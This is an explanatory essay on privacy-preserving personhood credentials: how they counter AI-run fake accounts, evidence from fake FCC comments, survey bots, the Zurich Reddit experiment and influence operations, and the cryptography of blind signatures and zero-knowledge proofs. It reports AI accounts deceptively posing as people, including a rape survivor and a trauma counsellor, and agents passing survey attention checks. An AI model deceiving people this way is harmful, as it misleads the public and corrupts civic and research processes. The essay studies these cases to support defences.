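# Privacy-preserving proof of personhood as a defence against AI impersonation at scale

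## What a personhood credential is and what it is meant to stop

A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets its holder prove to a website or app that they are a real person, without revealing anything else about themselves. An issuer, which could be a government, a nonprofit or a company, checks each applicant once and gives each at most one credential. The holder keeps it on a phone and can use it with any number of online services. It is one form of proof of personhood, which is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real and distinct person.

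People have run fake accounts for decades, but each account took human labour, which limited their number and quality. AI removes much of that labour. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper by thirty-two authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford, MIT and elsewhere, argues that AI-run accounts are getting harder to tell from people and cheaper to run, and that the usual defences are failing. AI can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and can fake the selfie with a driving licence that some sites demand. Phone numbers, another common check, are too easy to get in bulk. The paper warns that services may respond by demanding everyone's legal identity, and proposes the credential as a way to avoid that.

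### Two kinds of impersonation

"Impersonation" covers two different frauds, and a personhood credential does much against only one of them.

Suppose a state energy board invites public comment on a solar farm. One campaigner has a language model write a thousand letters, each from an invented resident with a name, a street and a grievance, and the board takes them for a thousand people's opinions. Something like this is already happening. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes a run of seemingly fake comments to officials in several US communities, all aimed at blocking renewable energy. On a much larger scale, Adler and colleagues cite nearly 18 million bot-generated comments in the 2017 consultation on net neutrality at the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, when the methods were crude by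 today's standards. If the comment form asked for a personhood credential and took one letter per holder, the campaigner could submit only one letter, plus one for each real person they recruited. The board would still not know anyone's name. It also would not know whether a machine wrote a letter, because the credential limits how many letters each person can submit, not what they contain.

Suppose a woman answers the phone and hears a clone of her son's voice say that he has crashed the car and needs money. A personhood credential hardly helps her, because the scammer is a real person who may well hold a valid credential and could prove it during the call. The scammer is lying about which person is speaking, so she needs evidence of identity, or a secret that she and her son agreed on beforehand, such as a family password.

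Adler and colleagues accept that a credential cannot check whether someone is using their own likeness, but they see an indirect benefit. A company that sells voice or video clones could cap the number per credential and refuse later sign-ups from anyone it catches abusing them. This would deter some people, but not a scammer who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer, because no company could enforce those limits.

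The invented letter-writers are an example of a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman with sixteen personalities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) is about peer-to-peer networks, which guard against faulty or hostile computers by giving the same job to several of them. If one computer can pose as a hundred, the attacker may control every supposed backup. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how closely they coordinate. So someone has to vouch for participants, and the design question is how little the voucher needs to know about them.

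Knowing users' real names may do very little to prevent abuse. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, blame bad behaviour online more on disposable identities than on anonymity, because a banned user can open another account. Ford (2015), in *Let's verify real people, not real names*, makes the same point about Facebook's demand for real names. It helps Facebook to know that a user called Alice has only one account, but her name is no guide to whether to trust her.

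### Four claims about whoever is behind an account

It helps to keep apart four things that a service might want to know.

CAPTCHAs were meant to test whether a user was human. Even when they worked, one patient person could solve a thousand of them and open a thousand accounts.

Preventing a Sybil attack depends on establishing that each credential belongs to a different person. This is much harder than establishing that an applicant is a person, because the issuer has to check every applicant against everyone who enrolled earlier, a process called deduplication.

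Passports and national e-IDs (state-backed systems for proving legal identity online) are used to check whether someone is a particular named person. A bank needs to know this, and so does the woman faced with an AI clone of her son. The energy board doesn't need to know it if it only wants to count each resident once.

Even if a human opened the account, a human may not be using it now.

A personhood credential is evidence that its holder is a real person, distinct from other holders, and it deliberately withholds the holder's name. It provides little evidence that the person is present, since it shows only that whoever is using it controls a secret that once belonged to a human being. The holder may have rented it out or left an AI agent in charge of it. Adler and colleagues welcome some of this, and propose that people use credentials to vouch for their AI assistants. They also concede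 that someone could hand a verified dating profile to an AI and have it defraud people. They argue that one such profile does less damage than hundreds running in parallel. This is fair, though the people that profile defrauds are still harmed.

### The 2024 proposal

One of the two requirements Adler and colleagues set is that the issuer must aim to give each person only one credential. This takes a check at enrolment, when a person applies, and later protection against theft and transfer. Either the credential expires or the holder must periodically show that they are the person it was issued to.

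The other requirement is privacy. A holder must have a separate pseudonym at each service, and nobody must be able to connect them. This property, called unlinkability, has to hold even if the services and the issuer pool all their records, so the issuer should store as little as it can about who enrolled. A service should learn only that this user holds a valid credential and, if the user agrees, that they have not used it there before. This protection covers only the credential, so websites can still recognise people by their browsers. Adler and colleagues say that credentials do not solve this problem.

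Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but a person can hold credentials from several issuers. This is a deliberate compromise. With a single issuer, anyone who distrusted it would have to use it anyway or go without a credential, and losing a credential would be serious. With no limit, credentials would not stop fake accounts. If a forum accepts three issuers, a determined person can get three accounts, which is a nuisance but much less of a problem than a hundred. However, the forum's protection is only as good as the most careless issuer it accepts. An issuer could also cheat by quietly making credentials for people who do not exist.

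Suppose a state offers a credential to anyone with a tax number, as in the paper's example, and Ana, a resident, wants one. Her phone creates two linked keys, a private one that never leaves the phone and a public one that she can share. She proves to the tax office that the number is hers. The office checks that nobody has already enrolled with that number, marks it as used, and adds her public key to a list of valid keys. It keeps no record of which key came with which number.

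Later Ana joins a political forum that asks for proof that she is a person. Her phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. Here it shows that she holds the private key to one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. The phone also sends a nullifier, a code that it computes from her secret and the forum's name. The same secret and forum always produce the same code, so if she tries to open a second account, the forum will notice the repeat and can refuse. Her code on a dating site is different, so the two services can't link her accounts by comparing codes. The tax office isn't told about either account. If the forum bans her, it blocks her code, and she cannot use that credential to come back under another name.

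Privacy makes it harder to cancel a lost credential. If Ana loses her phone, the office does not know which key is hers, because it deliberately avoided linking her to one. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so that a lost credential soon stops working. The office also has to be honest or careful about what it records, since the time at which each key joined the list could be enough to identify her. Blind signatures are a remedy, because they let an issuer sign a value it cannot see.

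### The premise

Personhood credentials depend on AI being unable, in the authors' view, to pass for a person offline or break strong cryptography. Tobin South, one of the authors, said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that "AIs can't turn up at the DMV", the office that issues driving licences in the United States.

The offline half of the defence depends on how the issuer checks applicants. Adler and colleagues would let an issuer enrol people without meeting them, since a passport is evidence that its holder once went through some in-person procedure. But the issuer then has to check the passport itself, for instance by reading the signed data on its chip, because AI can fake a photograph of a document. Enrolling people on the strength of a selfie fails for the same reason. The cryptographic half rests on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that no person or machine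 could solve efficiently when the paper was written in 2024.

The premise is also only about machines. It does nothing to stop a person who enrolled honestly from selling the credential the next morning.

The system's root of trust is whatever the issuer relies on at enrolment, and there are four main kinds. Government documents are already hard to collect in quantity, but around 850 million people have none. Biometrics, such as the company World's iris scans, work for nearly everyone but require sensitive data and trust in the scanner. Vouching, where existing holders attest to a newcomer, needs no state or scanner, but someone with two separate circles of friends may be able to get two credentials. Physical gatherings rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once, but they only work if people attend.

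### Where the idea comes from

Both of the 2024 requirements already appear in David Chaum's *A New Paradigm for Individuals in the Information Age* (1984). Chaum, a cryptographer, was worried in the early 1980s about what he called a dossier society, in which companies and public offices use identifying numbers to join up their records on each person. He proposed that people carry a small computer that gives every organisation a different pseudonym. Nobody could have more than one pseudonym with the same organisation, and the organisations could not match them up even if they all conspired.

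An anonymous credential is a digitally signed statement whose holder can prove it valid without showing anything that identifies them. Chaum (1985), in *Security Without Identification*, explained the idea with a paper analogy. You write all your pseudonyms on a slip of paper, each in a zone that belongs to one organisation, and seal the slip with carbon paper in an envelope whose window shows a single zone. The organisation signs across the outside, and the carbon paper copies its signature along the whole slip. You then move the slip to a new envelope whose window shows another organisation's zone. That organisation sees only the signature and its own pseudonym for you.

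Someone could still cheat by filling in two slips. To prevent this, Chaum added an "is-a-person" organisation, which would check a thumbprint against those on file and sign only one slip per person. The signed slip was in effect a personhood credential with a biometric root of trust. Chaum thought the file fairly harmless because the organisation could not link the prints with anything else.

In *Sybil Parties*, a draft paper, the computer scientist Bryan Ford (2006) proposed a scheme that needed no thumbprint. On one day a year, people would gather at parties near their homes. Everyone who came would get one anonymous account and a mark in indelible ink, and nobody would show ID. Ford wanted to stop spam, vandalism on Wikipedia and the stuffing of online ballots. A weakness of the draft was that users had to trust a server that knew which accounts belonged to the same person.

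*Proof-of-Personhood* (Borge, Kokoris-Kogias, Ford and colleagues, 2017) gave the idea its present name and a cryptographic design. People gather in person, and the doors close at a fixed time. The organisers then take one public key from each guest, stamp the guest with ink and publish the list of keys. A guest can later sign as "someone on this list". Each signature carries a tag that stays the same whenever that guest uses the same service, much like a nullifier. Guests have to trust only that at least one organiser and one of the organisers' servers are honest. The scheme was meant for a cryptocurrency in which each person counts once, rather than each computer or coin.

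Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, later compared these gatherings with documents, biometrics and vouching, and found that only a federation of the gatherings could plausibly be inclusive, equal, secure and private at once. Ford describes the comparison as informal, and it favours an approach Ford invented. Its test is harder than the 2024 paper's because Ford has online voting in mind and wants protection against bribery and coercion, while Adler and colleagues mostly hope to make credentials scarce and expensive to trade.

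Whether such credentials are worth building depends on two questions. The first is whether they would shrink campaigns run from thousands of fake accounts, given that services must first adopt them, people must enrol, and some holders will rent theirs out. The second is whether the system could run for years without becoming a way to track what people do online, given that governments and companies have strong reasons to want that information.

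## Measurements of AI-run fake accounts and of the checks now in use

A limit of one account per person hinders a campaign only if the campaign needs more accounts than it has people. Some campaigns need millions of identities and others need only seven, so whether the limit works depends more on that number than on the quality of the AI.

### Campaigns that depend on numbers

The best-documented example is the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, which predates modern language models. The commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and concluded that 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

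One college student who supported the net neutrality rules sent 7.7 million of the fake comments. Marketing firms working for the broadband industry's lobbyists sent more than 8.5 million against the rules, plus half a million fake letters to Congress, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality* (2021). The investigation did not establish who sent another 1.6 million. One firm, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The firms used gift cards and sweepstakes to attract people, but the campaign also filed comments under real people's names and addresses without their consent. Some of those details came from a data breach, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*. Adler and colleagues call all 18 million comments bot-generated, which is a little misleading because nearly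 half came from companies working for a client.

A rule of one comment per personhood credential would have limited the student who submitted 7.7 million comments to one. It would have reduced the marketing firms' total almost as sharply. Anyone with a stolen list can type in other people's names, but each person's credential is on their own phone. The firms would have had to persuade each person to use it, so their total would have fallen to the number of people willing to do that for a gift card.

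This is about the best case for credentials that exists, though the investigation cannot show how many fakes a much weaker check, such as a confirmation email, would have stopped. It is also unclear how much the fakes mattered. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, calls the reaction overwrought and attributes it to a misconception about what these consultations are. An agency has to weigh the arguments it receives, and receiving the same argument a million times does not make it stronger. The fake letters to Congress are harder to dismiss, since politicians do care how many voters have written.

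Schneier on Security (2021) pointed out that the scheme came to light because it was crude. AI can write comments that look genuine, so a similar investigation of a campaign run today would probably undercount the fake ones.

Paid online surveys are another target, because each completed questionnaire earns money. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent to fill them in. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which survey firms plant to catch careless people and bots, and it also got through logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines (Westwood, 2025, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*). Corrupting a survey takes far fewer identities than flooding the FCC. In a poll of 1,500 people, a two-point lead is 30 people, so adding 31 false answers for the other candidate reverses it.

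Westwood showed that this can be done, but not that people are doing it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports an attempt to measure how often it happens, led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. Gordon's team collected about 4,800 responses through 12 companies, and its software flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a human. It flagged about 16% of the 400 responses from a thirteenth company, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, worse than those of the AI chatbots that the team ran for comparison, so Gordon suspects they came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

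Prolific paid for this study and has a stake in the answer. Westwood, who declined to take part, objects that nobody outside the company can test the software. In a trial, the software caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. That is impressive, but a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of people would still have had a fair chance of flagging none of the 124, so a rate below 1% is hard to tell from zero. The team also chose participants with high approval ratings, so its result describes the better end of the market. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Gordon, argue more broadly that Westwood's warnings overstate the danger and conflate separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

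Limiting each person to one account would stop someone from joining a survey panel fifty times, but not from letting an AI write their answers. Prolific already advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked", yet in a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants recruited there tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. This is a reason to suspect chatbot use, though not proof of it.

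Some apparent bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman traced bot-like answers to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. A personhood credential would admit each of them once.

Meta estimates that duplicate accounts make up about 10% of its monthly active users and false accounts about 4%. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) quotes these figures in proposing a part of the web that admits only visitors a person vouches for. Meta defines a duplicate as an extra account that someone keeps beside their main one. False accounts include harmless mistakes, such as a personal profile opened for a business, as well as accounts meant for spam. A strict limit of one account per person would therefore mainly affect people with a second account, many of whom only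 use it to keep work separate from friends. The estimates rely on the judgement of Meta's staff and don't measure how many of the accounts are run by AI.

Figures for bot traffic are even less useful, because they include search engine crawlers, which don't pretend to be anybody, and because one program can request a million pages without opening an account. Porcelli cites an estimate that automated traffic made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. On the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, humans made 47% of requests for web pages as of December 2025.

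### Campaigns that need a handful of identities

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running AI accounts there. Over about four months, the accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments without the knowledge of the moderators or users. The AI posed as, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model guessed the recipient's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts so that the AI could tailor its argument.

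Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, which gives a convenient measure of success. The researchers' draft reported that AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. They dropped plans to publish after the outcry, and the result has other weaknesses. The human comparison came from ordinary comments on the forum rather than from people assigned at random to reply. The AI was also free to invent a relevant life story, unlike honest users, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from argument and how much from lying.

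The moderators listed 13 accounts, and Reddit had already removed others. A limit of one account per person would only have inconvenienced the researchers. They posted more than 1,700 comments in four months, or about 14 a day, which one busy account could manage. But one account could not have used all the personas, because any reader could look through its history and see that its claims to be a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor contradicted each other. The researchers would have needed to borrow credentials from a few colleagues or use less varied personas.

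The operations that OpenAI reported in October 2026 needed even fewer identities (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write to editors and produce batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

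A personhood credential would have worked mainly against the operation's comments, which hardly anyone noticed. It would have done little about the articles, because seven real people could have supplied seven valid credentials, and the pitches reached editors by email rather than through a sign-up form that could require one. The editor needed to know whether the journalist existed and had written the work listed on the CV, which a credential without a name can't establish.

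The Russian operation used only one invented person, through whom its operators appear to have controlled a research centre in Latin America. The centre's local staff did genuine research, apparently without knowing who was behind it, and every one of them could have passed a personhood check honestly. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

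OpenAI can report only the operations it catches on its service, and it counted articles and likes, not changes in opinion. Its cases may well overrepresent either small, careful campaigns or careless ones, and there is no way to know which. Still, OpenAI concluded that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though some of the work had become easier.

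### The forecast of AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science* by 22 authors, forecasts a much larger threat but does not measure it. It defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. The authors expect that one operator could run thousands of personas, which might settle into communities for months, like one another's posts, and create the impression that most people agree on something. They present their claims as conditional, saying the harms "may materialize" depending on how platforms rank and police posts.

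The Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which Schroeder and colleagues cite, is a reason for caution. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think that human operators were too slow and expensive to do better, and that AI removes those limits. That is plausible, but the operations OpenAI described in October 2026 were not swarms.

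If swarms do arrive, a limit per person would work better against them than against any other threat in this section, because a thousand personas would need a thousand credentials. Schroeder and colleagues support a similar measure, verified accounts that can still post anonymously, with repeated checks to catch stolen ones. They also warn that "proof-of-human" is not a complete solution, because millions of people online have no identification, biometrics put privacy at risk and attackers can hijack verified accounts.

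### Whether people can tell AI from humans

Users can't reliably spot a fake persona by chatting with it over text, so services have more need of credentials. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants chatted for five minutes with one partner and then guessed whether it was a person. They judged GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans.

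Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a follow-up that was harder for the AI, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each participant chatted with a human and an AI side by side for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants, and analysed 1,023 games. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it had instructions to play a particular character, and in 36% when it did not. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, which suggests that they were not just guessing. Participants who knew more about language models were not consistently better at picking the human.

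A five-minute typed conversation with a stranger is a short test, and a longer one might expose more. But these participants knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to find it. People scrolling through a comment thread rarely try that hard, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4.5. People seem to do no better when they only read a text. Porcelli mentions a study in which 4,600 participants could not detect self-presentations that a language model had written.

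Imitating a specific person is harder, because the judge knows the original. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate the paper's lead author with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave the model 434,085 messages from ten years of the author's conversations, a personality test, notes on writing style and a short autobiography. They recruited 20 of the author's friends and told them they were playing a guessing game with other people.

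In ten rounds the AI and a friend both pretended to be the author, and the judge picked the AI in seven. In twenty rounds the AI competed with the author, and the judge picked the author in thirteen. The researchers say that, with so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance. When they asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. Several friends had noticed that the AI overdid the author's habits, such as using emojis.

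This result does not prove that a machine can already replace your friend, because the study had only one target, who was also one of the researchers, and every judge was a man. Friends also did poorly in a separate round without any AI, identifying the right person in only 17 of 30 games. The rules help to explain this, because players had to stick to an assigned topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the organisers discouraged questions like what one friend had given the other for a birthday. Those questions would settle the matter fastest, and they work on the same principle as a family password. A personhood credential would not help the judge, because both players could have one.

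### How the current checks hold up

Services also use automated checks, and CAPTCHAs are the weakest of them. Porcelli, who argues for a replacement, collects other researchers' experiments. One program passes every challenge in a widely used version of Google's reCAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs, and in a test of seven solving services and six AI agents, such challenges were broadly ineffective. Some newer designs, which also examine how a visitor acts on the page, still stop AI agents, but an adaptive program defeats each one within months. The puzzles have also become harder for people. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would struggle to stop the oldest workaround, which is paying people to solve the puzzles.

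A phone number works as a crude personhood credential because most people have only one or two. Porcelli objects that a number costs an attacker the same as it costs an ordinary user, so the protection depends on the price of another number, which can be very low, as the markets in fake accounts show. Phone numbers are also bad for privacy, because a forum, a shop and a dating site that hold the same person's number can easily match their records.

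A selfie with an identity document ties an account to a person more firmly, if the service can be sure that the pictures are real, but Adler and colleagues warned that AI can fake them. When the check works, it collects far more than a service needs to count people. Porcelli reports that in US states that require websites to check visitors' ages, one company serves more than 60% of the sites that do so, and it often asks for a face photo, a government ID and the name of the site. Very few companies therefore hold records of who visits which sites. Real-name laws extend this danger to ordinary posting. The check also covers only sign-up, and the copying and pasting on Prolific happened after the company had checked everyone's ID.

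Software that detects fake accounts has the advantage of requiring no effort from honest users, but AI has weakened most forms of it. Programs that judge a single account by its profile and behaviour were trained on older bots. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on simulating Telegram discussions to test detection tools, cites an experiment in which these programs lost accuracy against a simulated network of AI-run accounts. Programs that judge the text itself are unreliable on short posts in several languages. A third approach looks for groups of accounts that behave too much alike, for example by posting the same link within minutes. However, language models make it easy to vary the wording and timing, and a real protest movement can look coordinated too.

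Detection can still work where the defender sees more than the finished post. Prolific's software did well on its own surveys, Reddit removed some of the Zurich accounts before the moderators knew of them, and OpenAI found the fake Iranian journalists through what their operators typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI's method fails against operators who run a freely downloadable model.

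## Cryptographic proofs that hide the holder

Any service that collects a phone number or identity document can match it against other services' records. A personhood credential improves on this only if people can use it repeatedly without revealing data that links one use to another. The format behind many digital driving licences doesn't allow this, even when it hides the holder's name.

### Why hiding the name is not enough

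Governments protect digital IDs with digital signatures. The issuer uses a private key to compute a signature from the document, and anyone can check that signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the document, the check fails. Many issuers use a standard signature scheme called ECDSA.

Selective disclosure lets a holder show some attributes and withhold the rest. Suppose Ana's digital licence covers her name, her date of birth and the fact that she is over 18. The issuer joins a long random number, called a salt, to each attribute and runs each pair through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that nobody can reverse. It then signs the list of codes. To prove that Ana is over 18, her phone sends the signed list, the "over 18" attribute and its salt. The service recomputes the code, finds it on the list and checks the signature. Without the salts, a service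 could work out Ana's date of birth by hashing every possible date and looking for a match, since a century has fewer than 40,000 days.

The forum that asked for Ana's age doesn't receive her name, but it receives the same signature every time, along with the same device key, a public key that ties the licence to her phone. Either one works as a serial number. If Ana has shown her full licence to an online bank, the bank and the forum can compare signatures, and the forum then has her name. Anja Lehmann, a cryptographer at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, concludes in *EU Digital Identity & Anonymous Credentials* (2025) that this makes selective disclosure useless. That is a little strong, because a shop that shares nothing still learns less about Ana than it would from the full licence, but it is fair for a system that has to withstand services pooling their records.

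The usual fix is for the issuer to send Ana's phone a batch of copies of the licence, each with its own salts, device key and signature. The phone uses each copy once, so two services have no signature in common to compare. Frigo and shelat of Google (2024) point out in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* that each person could need thousands of copies, all of which the phone has to track. Expiry times can also identify people if they are too precise.

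The patch fails if the issuer colludes with a service. The issuer made every copy, so if it has kept a list of the signatures it gave Ana, the service can send it a signature and ask whose it is. Lehmann (2026), in *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials*, says that batches of ECDSA signatures cannot prevent this. The digital identity wallet that every EU state must offer by the end of 2026 uses such batches, and Lehmann argues that it therefore fails the unlinkability requirement in EU law.

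*Invisible Traces* (Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues, 2026) shows that an issuer could tamper with the copies so that any service with a short tracing key could identify holders by itself. Users would have no way to detect it. This weakens a possible defence of batches, that tracing people would probably be noticed because it would take a huge archive and regular contact between the issuer and the services.

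The tampering is possible because the issuer chooses numbers that are supposed to be random. For example, it could encrypt Ana's ID number and use the result as a salt. The salt would look random, but a service with the key could decrypt it. Burmeister and colleagues propose lightweight changes that provably counter such tampering. An issuer could still keep a list of everything it signed, so batches protect holders from services but not from the state that issues the ID.

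### Blind signatures

An issuer cannot keep a list of signatures it has never seen. The carbon-lined envelope that Chaum used to explain anonymous credentials has an exact mathematical equivalent. The example below uses RSA, a widely used signature scheme, with very small numbers.

The issuer publishes two numbers, n = 33 and e = 3, and keeps a third, d = 7, secret. All the arithmetic is modulo 33, so only the remainder after dividing by 33 counts. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power 7. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3, which gives back the original number.

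1. Ana's phone picks a random token, 4, and a random blinding factor, 5. It cubes the blinding factor (125, which leaves 26) and multiplies the result by the token (104, which leaves 5). It sends 5 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that Ana is entitled to a token and signs the 5. Five to the power 7 is 78,125, which leaves 14. It returns 14.
3. The phone removes the blinding by dividing by 5. Modulo 33, this is the same as multiplying by 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which leaves 1. So it computes 14 × 20 = 280, which leaves 16.
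4. Ana now holds the token 4 and its signature 16. A service cubes 16 to get 4,096, which leaves 4, so the signature is valid.

This works because the issuer has in effect computed 4⁷ × 5²¹. Modulo 33, raising a number to the power 21 gives back the same number, so 5²¹ is 5. Dividing by 5 leaves 4⁷, which is 16, the signature the issuer would have made if it had seen the token.

Suppose the service gives the pair (4, 16) to the issuer and asks whose it is. The issuer's log shows that Ana sent 5 and received 14, and that another applicant, Ben, sent 7 and received 28. Ana's entry fits the pair if her blinding factor was 5. Ben's fits if his was 10, because 4 × 10³ = 4,000, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. Every entry in the log fits the pair with some blinding factor, and each factor was equally likely, so the log contains no clue to who holds the token.

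No amount of computing power would let the issuer trace tokens from the log. Personhood credentials assume that AI cannot break strong cryptography, but here that assumption is needed only to prevent forgery. Someone who learned to factor very large numbers could forge new tokens but still could not trace old ones.

In practice n has more than 600 digits, and the issuer signs a hashed and padded version of the token. Without the hashing and padding, anyone could pick a signature, say 2, cube it and present 8 as a signed token.

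### Privacy Pass

The Privacy Pass protocol uses tokens like these on the web. Its developers designed it in 2018 to spare users of Tor, a network that hides people's IP addresses, from repeated CAPTCHAs. A service sends a visitor a challenge that lists the issuers it accepts, and the visitor's browser replies with a token it collected earlier. The service checks the signature and checks that nobody has spent the token there before. It doesn't need to contact the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn of the visit.

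Current issuers vouch only that someone solved a puzzle or owns a genuine device. Porcelli proposes an issuer that would check a person's EU national ID and then sign a limited number of tokens. The ID would reach the issuer without a name or any other attribute, so the issuer would record only a pseudonym and how often its holder had collected tokens. If the state ran the issuer or obtained its records, it could match the ID to a person, but it could not see where that person used the tokens.

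Though the arithmetic is sound, an issuer could still identify Ana by signing her tokens with a key that it uses for nobody else. In Porcelli's design, browsers prevent this by accepting only keys on a public list. Timing can also identify her. If Ana collects a token at nine o'clock and a forum receives one a second later, the issuer and the forum can together guess that it is hers. Browsers can reduce this risk by collecting tokens well before they need them.

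The phone's software has to be trustworthy too, since anyone who could predict its blinding factors could undo the blinding. *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* (Kutyłowski and Sobolewski, 2026) reports practical attacks on the protocol in a "black-box" setting, where users can observe a program's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) also describes practical drawbacks of tokens. Each token can be used only once, because two services that received the same one could link the two visits. Issuing a token takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, so 1,000 requests need about 500 kilobytes. If Ana misbehaves, the service can refuse her current request but can't recognise her next token. It also can't cancel her remaining tokens, which stay valid until the issuer changes its key.

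### Signatures made for repeated proofs

Alternatively, the credential can stay on the phone, and on each visit the phone proves that it has one. *SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026), a survey of anonymous credentials for identity wallets, describes two ways to do this. One uses signatures designed for such proofs, and the other uses more general proofs about ordinary signatures.

Signatures designed to hide the holder rely on a short exchange called a Schnorr proof. Suppose Ana's secret is 7, and everyone knows the number 13, which is 2⁷ modulo 23. The Schnorr proof lets her show that she knows the secret without sending it.

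1. Her phone picks a random number, 5, and sends 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The service replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The phone computes 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so it can subtract 22 and send 4.
4. The service checks that 2⁴ equals 9 × 13³ modulo 23. Both are 16, so it accepts.

An impostor who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one challenge. Anyone who could answer two different challenges after sending the same 9 could work out the secret by subtracting one answer from the other. Real systems have so many possible challenges that an impostor has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

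The service learns nothing about the secret because it could have written the whole exchange itself without knowing the secret. It could choose the challenge 3 and the answer 4, then work backwards to the 9 that makes the check succeed. A proof with this property is called zero-knowledge.

In this simple version the 13 would become Ana's new serial number. The signature schemes that Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published in 2001, and a later family called BBS, avoid that. The issuer puts one signature on a list of values, including one tied to a key on Ana's phone. At each visit the phone disguises the signature with a fresh random number. It then uses a proof like the one above to show that it can turn the disguised version into a valid signature on the list. Ana can reveal some of the values and keep the others hidden inside the proof. The disguised signature and the proof are new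 at each visit, so even the issuer cannot recognise its own signature.

Ana can therefore use one credential as often as she likes. The Camenisch–Lysyanskaya scheme needed several hundred slow calculations for each use, but BBS is much faster. Lehmann's rough estimate is 10 milliseconds and one kilobyte per proof.

Anonymous credentials are hard to deploy mostly because of existing hardware. According to Frigo and shelat, many government issuers have signing hardware that supports only RSA or ECDSA, and seem unwilling or unable to replace it. The secure chips in phones have the same limitation, which matters more because the chip stops people from copying credentials. It holds a device key that nobody can extract and signs a new message with it at every visit. Without this protection, a campaigner could copy one perfectly unlinkable credential onto a thousand computers. Services would count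 a thousand different people, and nobody could tell which credential to cancel. Frigo and shelat call such copying the most critical obstacle to anonymous credentials.

Lehmann argues that issuers can change their signatures sooner than manufacturers can change the chips in people's phones. The issuer would sign with BBS while the phone kept using ECDSA, and a proof would connect the two. Celi and colleagues (2026) have drafted a specification for this kind of proof.

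### Proofs over the IDs that governments already issue

Frigo and shelat's own solution leaves both the issuer's equipment and the phone's chip as they are. Instead of sending the signed licence for the service to check, the phone carries out the checks itself and proves in zero knowledge that they succeeded. For a digital driving licence, the phone proves that it has a file for which all of the following are true:

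- the issuer's signature on the file is valid;
- the file contains the code for the attribute that Ana is disclosing, such as "over 18";
- the current time falls between the file's start and expiry times;
- the device key in the file belongs to a phone that has just signed the details of this particular visit.

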